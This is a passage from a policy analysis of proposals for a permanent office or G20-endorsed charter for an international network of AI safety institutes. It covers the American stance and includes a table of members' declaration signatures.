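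A more ambitious plan would be for Burnham to ask G20 leaders in 2027 to endorse a short charter for the Network. The Financial Stability Board is an encouraging precedent. G20 leaders created it at their London summit in 2009, when Britain last held the presidency, and later endorsed its charter. But they were responding to a financial crisis that had already hurt most of the governments at the summit. The memberships of the G20 and the Network also differ: Singapore and Kenya belong only to the Network, while China, India and Russia belong only to the G20. Leaders might reasonably refuse to endorse a body that their own countries could not join.

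Money would be less of a problem for Britain. According to EconoTimes, its latest Budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. An office for the Network would cost a tiny fraction of that.

### The American position

The United States has stayed in the Network while avoiding new international commitments on AI. The Trump administration decided in January 2026 to leave dozens of international organisations, but UK AISI still listed the United States as a Network member in July. The US institute also supplied the main draft for the Network's July guide.

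American leaders have been less willing to sign political texts. President Donald Trump rejects global rules for AI, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), an account of Burnham's first speech at the UN. Burnham nevertheless announced there that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting in November, but the United States did not sign. On 30 November, Bessent discussed Britain's G20 plans with the British chancellor, John Healey.

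This suggests that the administration will talk to anyone and work closely with individual allies, but will not endorse international oversight of AI. A treaty is therefore unachievable for now, as is a charter that would let other governments review American conduct.

American officials might support a different proposal, for a small office that keeps test logs and updates guidance, because it would make no rules and could help spread the American testing methods that NIST wants to promote. They might also oppose it because it would create a permanent international staff working on AI, which some in Washington would regard as the start of the global governance that Trump rejects. The other members would have a better chance of winning American support if they called the office technical support, asked for little or no American money, and kept the word "governance" out of its mandate.

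Even if an American objection stopped the whole Network from adopting a charter, a smaller group of members could still go ahead. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom have already jointly promised a repository, and they could pay for a two-person office to run it without asking the other members to join. That office might put the Paris signatories ahead of the Network as a whole, and Singapore, which has led much of the joint testing, might have no say in it.

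### Where the ten members stand

The table shows who had signed the Call for Control at its launch and the Paris Call in November. The last column gives leaders' separate positions on international rules for AI. Neither the declarations nor the leaders' positions address a permanent office for the Network, and a blank cell does not indicate opposition.

| Member | Call for Control | Paris Call | Separate position on international rules |
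|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | | |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | |
| European Union | Signed by the Commission's president | | |
| France | | Signed | Macron wants stronger international regulation |
| Japan | | Signed | |
| Kenya | Signed | | |
| Singapore | Signed | | |
| South Korea | | | |
| United Kingdom | | Signed | Burnham seeks a G20 compact with independent safety checks |
| United States | | | Trump rejects global AI rules |
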